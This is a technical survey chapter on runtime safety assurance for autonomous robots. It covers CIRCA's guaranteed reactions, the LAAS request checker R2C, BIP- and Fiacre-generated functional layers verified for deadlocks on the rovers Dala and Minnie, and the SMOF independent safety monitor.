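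Dropping the alarm from the model reduced the planner's search from 330 states to 106. The robot could then guarantee to catch parts that arrived every 27 seconds instead of every 33. But the resulting plan had no response to an alarm, not even a best-effort one.

In the most instructive experiment, Musliner removed the guarantee that parts would not fall off the belt. Many fell even when parts arrived slowly, which he had not expected. Without the guarantee, the planner ranked picking up a part from the belt and from the table equally, and it happened to choose the table. Alarms kept interrupting the arm, which put the part back, pushed the button and returned to the same part while others fell off the belt. Giving the belt priority helped, and after Musliner also made the timing of the alarms irregular, the number of lost parts rose with the arrival rate as he had predicted.

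Best effort therefore guarantees no minimum performance, and anyone who gives up a guarantee has to check what the robot does instead. The thesis relies on human advice to choose a compromise and leaves automating that choice to future work.

### What the prototype demonstrated

The researchers applied CIRCA to a small mobile robot in hallways and then to the simulated arm. Musliner ran the scheduler on hundreds of variations of the packing task, with different goals and arrival rates. Most cycles contained 15 to 35 reactions, and the scheduler either found a cycle or rejected the plan in well under a minute. These results are good evidence that the method can plan a task of this size.

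Musliner's experiments with CIRCA are not evidence that a machine met a hard deadline. The real-time subsystem ran under Unix, which can pause any program to do something else. Selecting and monitoring a reaction took only about 70 microseconds on average, but Musliner could not give a worst case. In a test on a drawing program, a reaction that normally took about 5 milliseconds, or 12 when it had something to draw, sometimes took far longer because Unix was using the disk. The simulator's timing also varied, and a movement meant to last 3 seconds could take anywhere from 3 to 15. Musliner adjusted the arrival rates by hand for each experiment.

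He and his colleagues planned to move the program to an operating system with predictable timing, which he argued would take few changes. His argument is plausible, since the program reads messages in limited pieces and switches plans in a fixed number of steps. But the experiments test the planner's choices rather than the timing guarantee, which rests on the analysis.

### What the guarantee depends on

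According to *Circa*, a technical report on the system, CIRCA guarantees safety "in the world as modeled". The model has to contain every event that can happen, and each minimum delay has to be a true minimum. Including states that never occur only adds planning time, but leaving out a state that does occur can be disastrous, because the plan may contain no reaction to it. If someone speeds up the belt without changing the model, the parts fall off even though the robot carries out its plan perfectly.

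Every test and action also needs a known worst-case run time. In the packing task these times are mostly physical, since the arm needs 2.5 seconds to place a part, so a faster processor would relax few of the limits. Every action also has to succeed, and a gripper that occasionally drops a part violates this condition. The prototype could not handle faults in sensors, motors or processors, and Musliner assumed that other mechanisms would correct them.

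Sensor readings have to remain true long enough for the robot to act on them. Musliner and colleagues give the example of a system that checks a building's doors for people before demolishing it. Someone could enter after the check but before the explosion. Placing sensors in a ring around the building solves this, because a person who has not yet crossed the ring needs time to reach the door. With a ring 10 metres out and a top running speed of 10 metres per second, the reading stays valid for one second, and the system has to complete its whole reaction within that second. In the prototype, the designer had to check this condition by hand.

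The robot also needs a safe cycle it can reach and repeat while the planner works. For example, a mobile robot can stop, and the arm can stack parts on its table. If the robot must constantly watch for every possible situation to stay safe, the planner cannot divide the work into small plans and CIRCA loses its advantage. Musliner and colleagues recommend CIRCA for systems that have limited resources and can always tell which state they are in, and a single powerful controller where resources are plentiful. They concede that guarantees become probabilistic when the robot cannot fully observe its state.

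They defend a guarantee with so many conditions by comparing it to an error-correcting code for sending data, which protects only against known types of error but is still better than no protection. That is reasonable as long as people remember which errors the code covers. The comparison also leaves out the guarantee's dependence on the planner's software. Engineers verify a Simplex safety controller before the machine starts, whereas CIRCA's planner both writes the reactions and works out that they are safe, so an error in that part of the planner can produce an unsafe plan that carries a guarantee.

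### Later versions

Later work on CIRCA relaxed some of these conditions. Ella Atkins, with Durfee and Shin, applied the architecture to simulated aircraft flight. Too many things can happen to an aircraft for one plan to cover, so they assigned probabilities to the model's state changes and left very unlikely states out of the plan. The plan then fits the available resources, but its guarantee no longer covers everything in the model. They also added reactions that detect when the aircraft enters a state outside the plan, so that the planner can respond.

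Musliner moved to Honeywell, where he, Robert Goldman and other colleagues used a separate program to check the timing of each plan. The program used timed automata, which are state models with clocks that keep running as the system moves from state to state. The original planner had no such clocks. In the 1995 paper, for example, a plan could halt the arm and restart it in an endless loop while the alarm's 30 seconds ran out, and the planner had to ban such loops because it could not count the time spent in them. A verifier with clocks handles these cases directly. It also checks the planner's reasoning, although both rely on the same model.

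The Honeywell group then extended the method to teams. One aircraft might detect a threat that only another can respond to, so the plan needs to include a message between them. The deadline must cover both aircraft's intervals and run times, plus the longest message delay. If detection takes up to 60 milliseconds, the message 50 and the response 80, the team needs up to 190 milliseconds. A lost message breaks the guarantee unless the plan allows time to resend it.

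The group also studied how a planner should divide its time among several future phases of a mission. An aircraft cannot always wait for a better plan before it enters a dangerous phase, and entering with a poor one lowers its chance of survival. A higher-level component therefore decides which plan to improve next, based on how much each improvement is likely to help and how soon the phase begins. The planner has deadlines again in such missions, because the old plan keeps the aircraft safe only in the conditions it was built for.

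## Checking each request against rules: the LAAS request checker

CIRCA's planner designs the robot's quick reactions, but many other planners rely on services that engineers wrote beforehand, such as "take a picture" or "drive to this point". A service can work correctly and still do harm if the planner calls it at the wrong moment. LAAS, a Toulouse laboratory of the French research organisation CNRS, therefore added a component to its robots in the early 2000s that checks each call against formal rules about the robot's state.

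### From a plan to a stream of requests

Ingrand's *LAAS architecture* summarises the three levels of software on a LAAS robot. The top level, the decisional level, contains a planner, IxTeT, which schedules actions over time, and an executive, OpenPRS, which carries out the plan by running procedures that engineers wrote by hand. The bottom level, the functional level, is made up of modules that each manage one device or function, such as the laser scanner or obstacle avoidance. A higher level sends a module a request to start a service, and the module sends back a report when the service finishes, fails or stops early. The request and report checker, R2C, is the level between these two.

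A correct plan can still produce a dangerous sequence of requests. For example, a plan might tell a rover to photograph a rock while sending earlier pictures to an orbiter. OpenPRS expands the first action into requests to initialise the camera, turn the pan-tilt unit that carries it, and take the picture. A second procedure handles the transmission, and a third may be steering the rover. Each procedure can be correct on its own, but nobody has proved that their requests are safe in every order. Two procedures of five requests each can interleave in 252 ways, and three in 756,756.

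The executive does not wait for one service to finish before it requests another. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, explain that this lets the higher levels work at their own pace and with a simplified picture of the robot. But a request can then arrive when the robot is in the wrong state for it. They call such requests untimely and give the example of a satellite that fires its thrusters while its camera lens is unprotected.

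The software is so large that these conflicts are hard to find by reading the code. In *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues estimate that LAAS's most complex experiments use between half a million and a million lines of code. The programmers mostly know little about each other's components.

*Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (Py and Ingrand, 2004) describes the checker as a "safety bag", the term the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 uses for an external monitor written to a different specification from the software it monitors. The separate specification matters because a check derived from the plan would contain the same mistakes as the plan. R2C's rules come from a model of acceptable and dangerous states. Py and Ingrand report that, on real mobile robots, R2C caught design errors in the decisional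 components that would have had disastrous consequences. Such errors evidently reach the functional layer in practice, but we cannot tell from the trials how many dangerous sequences the rules failed to cover.

### One cycle of the checker

In each cycle, R2C collects the new requests and reports, updates its record of which services are running and how earlier ones ended, and checks the rules. It then passes each request to its module or rejects it. It can also kill a running service.

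The LAAS team set four requirements for this component. The first is observability, meaning that the checker must receive every event that could lead to a forbidden state. Requests between modules must therefore go through R2C too. If the navigation module could start a wheel service directly, the checker's record would be wrong from then on. Engineers have to change any module that calls another directly.

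The second requirement is controllability. The checker must be able to prevent the forbidden states, which it does by rejecting requests and killing services. The third is a synchronous cycle with a bounded run time. The checker checks all the events of a cycle together, so it cannot accept two requests that are dangerous only in combination. The fourth is verifiability, which requires a formal representation of the rules that engineers can analyse before the robot runs.

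R2C updates its record before it forwards a report to OpenPRS. Otherwise OpenPRS could receive a report that the camera was ready and request a picture while R2C's record still listed the camera as not ready.

When R2C rejects a request, the executive can try another procedure or report a failure to IxTeT, which then repairs the plan or makes a new one. *Using Adaptive Control Architecture to enhance Autonomous Mobile Robot Reliability* (Durand, Godary-Dejean and colleagues) presents this combination of detection and replanning as a way to tolerate faults. R2C always gives the same answer to the same request in the same state, so repeating a request cannot eventually get it accepted, as it can with a statistical test. The robot may still make no progress if the planner keeps returning to a plan that the rules forbid.

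### Two rules for a camera

Suppose a robot's camera sits on a pan-tilt unit. One rule forbids pictures before the camera has been initialised. The other forbids pictures while the unit is moving, unless the resolution is low, because motion blurs a detailed image. Let $P$ mean that the robot is taking a picture or has a request to take one, $I$ that the camera is initialised, $M$ that the pan-tilt unit is moving, and $L$ that the resolution is low. The forbidden states are those where

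$$P \land \bigl(\lnot I \lor (M \land \lnot L)\bigr).$$

Four yes-or-no facts give 16 combinations, and this formula forbids five of them. A table of all the combinations would double in size with every new fact, so the checker instead uses a structure much like an ordered binary decision diagram. LAAS engineers write the rules in a language called Exogen, and a compiler turns them into this structure. Such a diagram tests the facts in a fixed order, with a branch for each answer. It leaves out tests that cannot affect the outcome, and branches that lead to identical tests share them. Four tests are enough for the camera.

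| Test | If yes | If no | Can the checker change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a picture in progress or requested? | Next test | Allowed | Yes, by rejecting the request or killing the service |
| Has the camera been initialised? | Next test | Forbidden | No |
| Is the pan-tilt unit moving? | Next test | Allowed | Yes, by rejecting or killing the movement |
| Is the resolution low? | Allowed | Forbidden | No, the caller sets it |

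If the tests end at "forbidden", the checker looks back along the path for an answer it can change. When the camera is uninitialised, the only remedy is to refuse the picture. When the unit is moving and the resolution is high, the checker can refuse the picture or stop the movement, so the designer has to decide which takes priority.

$I$ becomes true only when the module reports that the camera has initialised successfully, not when initialisation is requested. A picture requested before that report fails the second test.

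The checker can enforce a rule only if every path to "forbidden" in the diagram includes at least one answer that the checker can change. Engineers can verify this before the robot runs. A rule that the battery must never fall below 10% charge fails this test, because no single request causes the fall and rejecting a request does not reverse it. Engineers would have to rewrite the rule as a restriction on the services that drain the battery.

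The checker can enforce other rules only after they are broken. Suppose the robot may drive only while its localisation service is running, and that service crashes. The crash report arrives after the crash, so the checker has no request to refuse and can only kill the driving service. The robot still needs time to brake, which took 1.5 seconds in the earlier wall example. The bounded cycle limits how long the checker takes to decide, but not how long the robot takes to carry out the decision.

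### Why the run time is bounded

According to Py and Ingrand, this structure bounds the checker's run time. No path through an ordered decision diagram tests the same fact twice, so with 30 facts each pass takes at most 30 tests. A full table for 30 facts would have more than a billion rows.

The diagram's size is less predictable than its depth because size depends on the order of the tests. With ten rules that each forbid a different pair of services from running together, the diagram needs 20 nodes if the two services in each pair are tested one after the other. It needs about 2,000 if the first members of all ten pairs are tested before any of the second members. The longest path has 20 tests in both cases, so a poor order takes more memory but not more time.

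### Five kinds of rule

Powell and colleagues later sorted such rules into five basic types, which they write in terms of two kinds of activity, $x$ and $y$. An activity is a service in progress. The examples in the table are invented.

| Rule type | Meaning | How to enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | $x$ may start only if a condition holds | Reject or queue $x$, or make the condition true | No picture before the camera is initialised |
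| Excluded start | $x$ may not start while $y$ is running | Reject or queue $x$ | No drill start while the wheels are turning, because the extra surge would overload the battery |
| Excluded execution | $x$ may not continue once someone requests $y$ | Interrupt $x$ | A stop request ends a drive |
| Exclusion | Both of the previous rules apply, so $y$ has priority | Reject or queue $x$ if $y$ is running; interrupt $x$ if a request for $y$ arrives | Driving gives way to work with the arm |
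| Mutual exclusion | $x$ and $y$ may never run together, and neither has fixed priority | Reject or queue the new request, or interrupt the running activity | Detailed pictures and pan-tilt movement |

An excluded-start rule restricts only one order of events. In the drill example, the wheels may start while the drill is already running. To keep the two from overlapping in either order, a designer needs exclusion or mutual exclusion.

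Queueing only delays a request, but Powell and colleagues do not consider it viable in practice because it can harm real-time performance. A queued request may also be out of date by the time it runs. For example, if a planner asks for a picture of a rock as the robot passes, a picture taken ten seconds later may show empty ground.

This leaves rejection and interruption. Under mutual rejection, the running activity finishes and the new request fails. That suits work that takes a lot of time or resources to repeat, but a long picture sequence would block an urgent camera movement. Under mutual interruption, a new request interrupts the running activity, so the urgent movement goes ahead. But two procedures that keep repeating their requests can prevent each other from ever finishing. Suppose a picture and a camera movement each take two seconds, and each procedure repeats its request one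 second after an interruption. Each activity then runs for one second before the other interrupts it, so neither finishes, even though the rule is never broken.

Dala, a wheeled rover that LAAS used for navigation experiments, had a five-module configuration with 21 safety rules in four families. The first family requires each module to complete an initialisation request before it runs any other service. In the second, certain requests interrupt certain activities listed in the module's description. The third requires a set of activities to finish successfully, in any order, before another may start. The fourth prevents certain pairs of activities from running at the same time and gives priority to the most recent request.

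GenoM, the tool LAAS uses to build its modules, enforces only the first two families of rules by itself. Those rules concern a module's own services, so the module can check them without information about the rest of the robot. Enforcing the other two families requires a component that receives requests for several modules. To test how well different versions of the functional layer enforced all 21 rules, Powell and colleagues sent mistimed requests to a simulated Dala.

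### What the checker cannot see

R2C records services, requests and reports. Bensalem, Ingrand and colleagues acknowledge that R2C controls how services run and interact but not what happens inside the modules.

A service in a GenoM module sets up its parameters, runs its main code repeatedly, and then shuts down safely. The checker records all these stages as one running service, from the request to the report. If the code gets stuck, no report arrives, and the record continues to show the service as running as permitted.

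Modules can also share data without sending requests, by writing results to shared memory areas, called posters, that other modules read. On Dala, the laser module publishes the distances to obstacles, the mapping module turns them into a map, and the navigation module uses the map to choose a speed, which the wheel module carries out. If the mapping module stalls, the navigation module may steer by an old map, and the robot may hit something that has moved. The same four services would still be running in a permitted combination, so the checker would find nothing to reject under a rule about services.

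Bensalem and colleagues list questions that nobody could answer with the robot architectures of the time, several of them about what happens inside the modules. One is whether the robot's speed is consistent with the range of its sensors and the time it takes to process their data. Another is whether a loop of perception and action is free of race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which programs happen to run. To control this internal behavior, they replaced R2C with a controller generated from a formal model of the modules.

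### Looking ahead over a mission

The LAAS rules can forbid a service because of what is running or has already happened, but they do not predict whether a permitted request will leave the robot unable to finish its task. For example, a rover that uses its battery on a permitted detour may never reach the place where it has to transmit its pictures.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, from June 2026, adds such a prediction to its rules about checkpoints, restricted areas, the goal and the fuel budget. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the checker simulates the next $H$ steps and accepts the command only if

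$$(\hat x_{t+k}, \hat z_{t+k}) \in S_p \cap S_m \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, H,$$

where $\hat x$ is the car's predicted physical state and $\hat z$ its predicted progress through the mission. $S_p$ contains the states with enough distance to other vehicles, enough time before a collision and enough room on the road. $S_m$ contains those from which the car can still complete the mission. If the command fails, the car stays in its lane and slows down.

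*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports tests in a motorway simulator. The researchers corrupted the planner's commands so that the car would skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or waste its budget. They tested each design on the same 108 runs.

| Layer beneath the faulty planner | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average interventions per run |
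|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex switch that checks only driving safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules checked in the current state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules and driving safety checked ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The Simplex switch had no information about the mission, so its zero detection rate follows from the design of the comparison. The third row is more informative because that monitor, much like R2C, tests rules against the present state. It detected many faults and intervened about thirty times per run, yet it completed no more missions than the planner did alone. According to the researchers, it often acted only after the mission had already deteriorated. Rejecting a request fully protects a camera, since it leaves the camera as it was, but it cannot restore fuel that the car has already burnt.

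The robot completed 52% of missions when the checker looked one step ahead and 54% at two steps, compared with 72% or 73% at four, six or eight. The researchers prefer four steps as a compromise between completing missions and avoiding needless interventions, but their evidence on needless interventions is weak. In runs without injected faults, the checker rejected 8% of feasible commands at four steps, 11% at six and only 2% at eight. The averages for these runs are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six runs per setting, so chance may explain the pattern.

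The researchers also placed the checker beneath a neural network that had learned to drive in the same simulator. In 36 runs per design, the network completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a Simplex switch and 75% with the mission checker. The gain therefore does not depend on one hand-written planner. But the faults in every run were kinds the checker was built to recognise.

Thirty of the runs with the checker failed, and in every one the fallback had already taken over at some point. The researchers conclude that the remaining problem is mostly recovery rather than detection, although detection was late or absent in nine of the 30. In 24 of the failures the car also broke a driving-safety limit, which is worse than not finishing the mission. The fallback had not been proven safe, because nobody had computed a set of states from which slowing down in lane keeps the car safe in dense traffic.

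## Generating the functional layer from a formal model

A request checker works from outside the modules, so it cannot detect a stalled service or out-of-date shared data. In the late 2000s, LAAS and Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, began to generate the functional layer from a formal model. The model defines every step the modules may take together, and a program called an engine runs the robot by carrying out only those steps. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2011) describes how they did this for the rover Dala.

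### GenoM and BIP

The method requires all modules to have the same structure. LAAS engineers have built their modules with GenoM, the "generator of modules", since the 1990s. For each module they write a description that lists its services, the data it publishes, how often its tasks run and which services interrupt each other. They also supply codels, short pieces of C or C++ that do the work. Each stage of a service has its own codel, and the main one usually runs over many cycles. GenoM fits the codels into a generic template to produce the module. Formalising the template once therefore makes it possible to translate every module automatically.

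The formal model uses BIP, Verimag's language for building programs from components. Its three letters stand for behaviour, interaction and priority.

- **Behaviour.** Each component is a small state machine. A wheel component might be either "stopped" or "driving", with a port named "start" that takes it from one to the other.
- **Interaction.** A connector joins ports of different components so that they fire together. It can carry a condition, called a guard. In a rendezvous, all the ports fire or none does. In a broadcast, one port fires and the others join if they are ready.
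- **Priority.** These rules decide which interaction goes first when several are possible.

In each round, the components report which ports are ready, and the engine computes which interactions their states and guards allow. It discards those with lower priority, fires one of the rest and lets the components involved run their code. A component cannot fire a port by itself, so a combination of services is impossible if no permitted interaction leads to it.

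### Translating the navigation module

Dala's navigation module steers the rover around obstacles to a target. Three of its services set parameters, one drives to the target and one stops. The translator turns the module into 27 components with 117 interactions, in about 4,000 lines of BIP.

A message box receives the requests. Each service has a controller that records whether the service is active and whether its last run finished successfully. Another component runs the codels, and timers set their pace. For each poster the module publishes, a component counts the clock ticks since the last update.

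When a request to drive arrives, the message box interrupts any services that the description lists as incompatible. It then fires a "trigger" port together with the matching port of the service's controller, and the controller starts the codels. Interrupting a service has priority over every other step of its controller, so the engine never runs another cycle of the main codel when it could interrupt the service.

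By default the trigger has no guard. To prevent driving before someone has set the speed, an engineer connects the trigger to the controllers of the two services that set the speed and the other parameters, through a connector whose guard requires both services to have finished successfully. A second connector with the opposite guard rejects the request with an error message.

The translation loses one feature of GenoM, the ability to run several copies of a service at once. Dala's battery module had a single service through which any device could register its power use. The team had to replace it with one service per device.

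### A rule between two modules

Dala must not take high-resolution pictures while it moves. The engineer connects the trigger for wheel movement, in the wheel module, to the status of the picture service, in the camera module. The connector has the guard

$$\lnot(\text{picture in progress} \land \text{high-resolution camera}).$$

If someone requests movement during such a picture, the guard is false, so the only interaction available to the engine is the one that rejects the request. Another pair of connectors handles a picture request that arrives while the rover is moving.

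Two requests that arrive together could still break the rule if both modules checked their guards before either service had started. The translator prevents this with a token that a message box must hold while it handles a request, so only one module can trigger a service at a time. The guards also read the actual state of the service controllers, whereas R2C kept its own record, which could differ from GenoM's.

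Other connectors on Dala stop the wheels when the antenna needs to transmit, or reject a device that would push total power demand above the battery's limit. The most useful addition checks the age of data, which R2C could not do. If the navigation module has not updated its speed command for more than ten ticks, the engine aborts the movement.

Bensalem and colleagues also developed a simpler notation for such rules, for example "$r_1$ before $r_2$" or "$r_1$ does not overlap $r_2$". A program translates rules in this notation into connectors.

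### What "correct by construction" covers

The engine enforces the rules in the module descriptions and the connectors, even if the procedures above contain bugs. Engineers can add rules without losing earlier guarantees, because a tighter connector only removes possible steps and so cannot make new states reachable. But removing too many steps can cause a deadlock, in which the functional layer can do nothing at all. A deadlocked layer still satisfies every rule while leaving a moving robot without control, so engineers have to prove separately that deadlock cannot occur.

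The guarantee does not cover the codels. BIP treats each one as a single step, on the assumption that it ends and has no side effects. If the mapping codel puts a wall a metre too far away, the engine still fires every interaction correctly and the robot drives into the wall. The guarantee also does not cover hazards that nobody turned into a rule. Proving the numerical code correct is a separate task, and Bensalem and colleagues cite another group's verification of a laser navigation component with a theorem prover as complementary to their own work.

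### What the team proved on Dala

The tool D-Finder looks for deadlocks without exploring every state. It computes the states each component could be in on its own ($CI$), the combinations that the connectors permit ($II$) and the states in which no interaction can fire ($DIS$). If no state satisfies

$$CI \land II \land DIS,$$

a deadlock is impossible. $CI$ and $II$ overestimate the reachable states, so a solution may be a false alarm. D-Finder then tightens the estimates or searches for a real path to the deadlock.

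The first important finding was a possible deadlock involving the navigation module's clock. All the timers had to tick together. If the message box interrupted a drive and was waiting to run the stop service, that service had to wait for other services to end, those services needed the next tick, and the clock could not tick until the message box had finished. The layer would have frozen while handling a request to stop. The team fixed this by letting the message box's timer skip a tick when it was not ready.

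The second deadlock came from a safety rule that barred the navigation module from reading a map older than a set age. When the map became too old, the module's scheduler waited for a new one, the shared clock waited for the scheduler, and the mapping module waited for the clock. The team added a connector that cancelled the drive when the map was too old, but D-Finder still found a deadlock when the drive was already ending, because the engine could not cancel it again. The final connector cancels the drive if one is running and otherwise lets the module continue, so the rule now only prevents the robot from continuing to drive on an old map.

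The table gives D-Finder's results for four of the 13 modules and for a group of five. Each state count in the first four rows is the product of the factors that the paper lists.

| Model | Components | Lines of BIP | Possible states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna | 20 | 1,645 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 14 s |
| Navigation | 27 | 4,013 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 8 min 16 s |
| Terrain map | 34 | 4,160 | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 13 min 42 s |
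| Wheels | 56 | 8,244 | 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 9 min 39 s |
| Laser, map, navigation, wheels and antenna together | 171 | 21,284 | 2.9 × 10<sup>90</sup> | 5 min 5 s |

Listing the navigation module's states alone would take more than a day at a billion states per second. The group of modules took less time than some single modules because the team used a newer version of D-Finder. The older version had needed over 40 minutes for groups of two and three modules.

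These are strong results for software of this size, but they have three limits. First, Bensalem and colleagues report no proof for all 13 modules together, and the camera module was not in the group of five, so the group result does not show that the picture rule is free of deadlocks. Second, D-Finder looked for global deadlocks, in which nothing can fire, so a single module that hangs while the others keep running would not count. Third, the freshness proof measures age in ticks. A tick lasts at least 10 milliseconds but may last longer, so on an overloaded computer the data could be older than the limit.

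### The cost of running the model

To measure the overhead, the team drove Dala on a short mission with the ordinary GenoM modules and again with the BIP version, five times each. The BIP version used about ten times as much processor time. Near the end of the run, processor load was 52% with the BIP version and 6.3% with the ordinary modules. The mission took only about four seconds longer, out of four and a half minutes, because the rover spent most of that time driving, turning its cameras and transmitting.

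The extra load came mainly from the engine, which computed every possible interaction in every round. The wheel module, which has many interactions and little computation, went from 1.7 to 108 seconds of processor time. The module that searches images for red rocks went from 6.9 to only 18.5 seconds. The team left out the safety rules to make the comparison fair, so it does not measure the layer's load with the rules in place.

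In a separate demonstration with the rules active, the researchers injected faults, and the engine blocked the unsafe actions and reported them to the executive. One filmed demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would miss a hazard.

Later versions of BIP model time directly. According to *Rigorous implementation of real-time systems*, a real-time engine reduced processor use and model size on a robot module, and it can stop execution when the program violates its timing constraints.

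### Checking and running the same model with Fiacre

A newer version of the generator, GenoM3, can produce formal models in several languages from the same module description. *GenoM3 Templates* (2018) describes templates for real-time BIP and for Fiacre, a language for describing the behaviour and timing of components. A compiler turns Fiacre into a time transition system, which extends a time Petri net with data. A Petri net represents a system as places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. In a time Petri net, each transition also has an earliest and a latest firing time. LAAS's TINA toolbox performs model checking, which means it explores the states the model can reach and checks whether a property holds in all of them.

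The Hippo engine runs the model on the robot. *Hippo* justifies this by explaining that the running code may not behave like the verified model if designers write the two in different languages. LAAS's *Presentation of the FIACRE/Hippo experiment* describes how one template yields two nearly identical models. In the version for TINA, a codel takes any time between zero and its declared worst case and may return any of its possible results, so the checker has to consider them all. In the version for Hippo, the engine runs the codel and uses the actual result.

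LAAS argues that the models must match the ordinary modules because the robot behaves the same with either, but concedes that this is "not a formal proof". A rare difference in timing might never appear in a demonstration. The offline results also depend on the declared worst-case times, though Hippo can report when a task overruns its period.

### Minnie and the late laser scan

Minnie is a four-wheeled Segway platform that patrols LAAS's car park and can reach 8 m/s. Ingrand (2019) reports in *Verification of Autonomous Robots* that it has nine modules with 170 codels. The codels contain 14,000 lines of code, or 200,000 with all the components and libraries. The formal model covers how and when the codels run, but not the code inside them.

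Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2021) report in *Hippo and GenoM* that Minnie's Hippo model has 1,780 transitions and runs at 10 kHz in a single process. The load is only 5–10% above that of the ordinary modules, far less than Dala's tenfold increase, though the two experiments used different engines and computers.

They also used TINA to check Minnie's timing offline. With the laser scanner in use, the model missed deadlines on a computer with fewer than three processor cores. *Formal Verification of Complex Robotic Systems on Resource-Constrained Platforms* describes models that include the scheduler for this purpose. Another check found that the longest delay before the robot begins to brake is 141 milliseconds, in which it travels 85 cm, implying a speed of 6 m/s. The slowest codel takes at most 43 milliseconds, and using that time as the delay would have allowed only 26 cm. The 141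 milliseconds is the $\tau$ in the stopping-distance formula, and a designer can rarely get it from a formal model.

LAAS then added a safety rule to the running model. The scanner sends new data ten times a second. If none arrives for 200 milliseconds, a small Fiacre process stops the wheels at once, without the usual gentle deceleration. At 5 m/s, Minnie travels a metre before the process reacts. When the team injected delays into the scanner module, the robot made emergency stops. A delay of 100 milliseconds did not always trigger one, because the gap between two scans could still be under 200 milliseconds.

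LAAS's *How to run the Fiacre/Hippo experiment with a monitor* gives a trace of the same rule on another robot, in simulation. The module commanded zero speed about 2.4 milliseconds after the limit expired, although the missing scan had arrived within a millisecond after the limit. A longer limit would avoid some of these needless stops but let the robot travel further on old data.

The BIP engine ran a similar rule on Minnie in September 2019, with a limit of two seconds, according to LAAS's *Presentation of the BIP Engine experiment*. The stop followed about 5 milliseconds after the monitor fired. But a robot moving at 5 m/s travels ten metres in two seconds. The trace also contains warnings of missed timing constraints from several modules even before the team injected the delay.

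*A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems* (Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues, 2023) presents the combined method, with a drone's flight controller as its main example. Because Hippo follows the model's rules exactly, each run on the drone corresponds to a sequence of steps in the model. Engineers can therefore prove properties such as worst-case delays offline and add monitors that prevent collisions or trigger an emergency landing in flight. LAAS's *Decisional Architectures* reports that Hippo has controlled a drone from its onboard computer at 10 kHz.

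### When the model is too large to check

Model checking quickly becomes impractical as modules are added, because their numbers of states multiply. *Statistical Model Checking of Complex Robotic Systems* describes a drone's navigation software that was too large for UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for timed systems. The researchers switched to UPPAAL-SMC, which simulates many random runs of the model and estimates how likely a property is to hold.

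If all of $N$ independent runs succeed, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per run is below $p$ once

$$(1 - p)^N \le 0.05.$$

Statistical checking takes about 3,000 runs for a limit of one in a thousand, and about three million for one in a million. It also needs a probability for each delay and outcome, whereas TINA needs only the limits on the delays. If long codel executions are rarer in the model than on the robot, the estimate will be too optimistic.

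*Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* instead translates GenoM3 modules into real-time BIP and checks the properties as the robot runs. This scales well because it examines only one run, but it cannot detect a deadlock before it happens.

LAAS has since extended the models to the programs that send the requests. *PROSKILL* (2024) presents a language for robot skills, which combine services with tests, loops and parallel steps, and translates them into Fiacre. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) does the same for behaviour trees, a common way to organise a robot's conditions and actions. Such models could reveal a bad sequence of requests before the robot runs. But these models still describe programs that people wrote, and LAAS lists learned perception and decision-making, and including people in the model, among its unsolved problems.

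### SMOF: a monitor that leaves the modules alone

Many robots run software that nobody can regenerate, because it comes from a supplier or has no GenoM description. Another group at LAAS developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) for these robots. SMOF produces rules for an independent monitor that measures a few physical quantities and can override the robot.

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, asking what could go wrong in each use of the robot and who could be hurt. They express each hazard as a condition on quantities that the monitor can measure. They then list the monitor's possible interventions, which either block a change or force one, and a model checker searches for a combination that works.

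Suppose a robot must not exceed 0.5 m/s while its arm is extended. The engineers divide speed into low (below 0.4), warning (0.4 to 0.5) and high (above 0.5), and the arm is either folded or extended. Of the six combinations, only high speed with the arm extended is forbidden. The monitor can brake, lock the folded arm, do both or do neither. A strategy assigns one of these four responses to each of the three states next to the forbidden one, so there are 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 possible strategies.

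One solution is to brake when the arm is extended in the warning range, and to lock the arm when it is folded at warning or high speed. A designer could easily omit the lock in the warning range. The arm might then extend just as the speed rises above 0.5, and the robot would go directly into the forbidden state. The checker finds such cases because it covers transitions where both changes happen in one step.

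SMOF also requires strategies to be permissive, meaning the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work. A strategy of constant braking would be safe, but the robot could never move. If no strategy is both safe and permissive, the engineers have to add an intervention, widen a warning range or accept less freedom for the robot.

The warning range has to be wide enough to give the monitor time to act. A robot that accelerates at 2 m/s² gains 0.1 m/s in 50 milliseconds, so in this example the brakes must take effect within that time. The model checker's results depend on the interventions working as described, which engineers must still test on the machine.

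### Comparing the effort

The effort depends mostly on the software a team already has.

| | Request checker (R2C) | Generated layer (BIP or Fiacre) | Independent monitor (SMOF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing modules | Reroute direct requests between modules | Keep GenoM modules, rewrite any others | Leave unchanged |
| What engineers supply | Rules about services | Rules about services and data, and worst-case times for timing proofs | Hazard analysis, measurable limits and interventions |
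| Main work afterwards | Deciding which service gives way | Repairing deadlocks and reducing models that are too large to check | Finding strategies that still let the robot work |
| What it misses | Stalled services and old shared data | Wrong results from codels | Hazards that its sensors do not measure |

For a team that already uses GenoM, generating the layer probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because the translation is automatic and reveals deadlocks that testing might never trigger. Any other team would spend most of its effort rewriting code. Minnie's 14,000 lines, for example, would have to be split into 170 codels, each with a worst-case execution time, before anything could be proved.

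With SMOF, engineers have to think more about hazards and less about software. A monitor with its own speed sensor can detect excessive speed from any cause, including a faulty codel, but it can't detect that a map is old unless it has access to the map's age. Teams can use both methods. LAAS calls safety monitors based on formal models the "ultimate safeguard" for cases that offline methods cannot settle, and lists their systematic deployment as remaining work.

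## Stopping a robot before obstacles and overriding a remote driver

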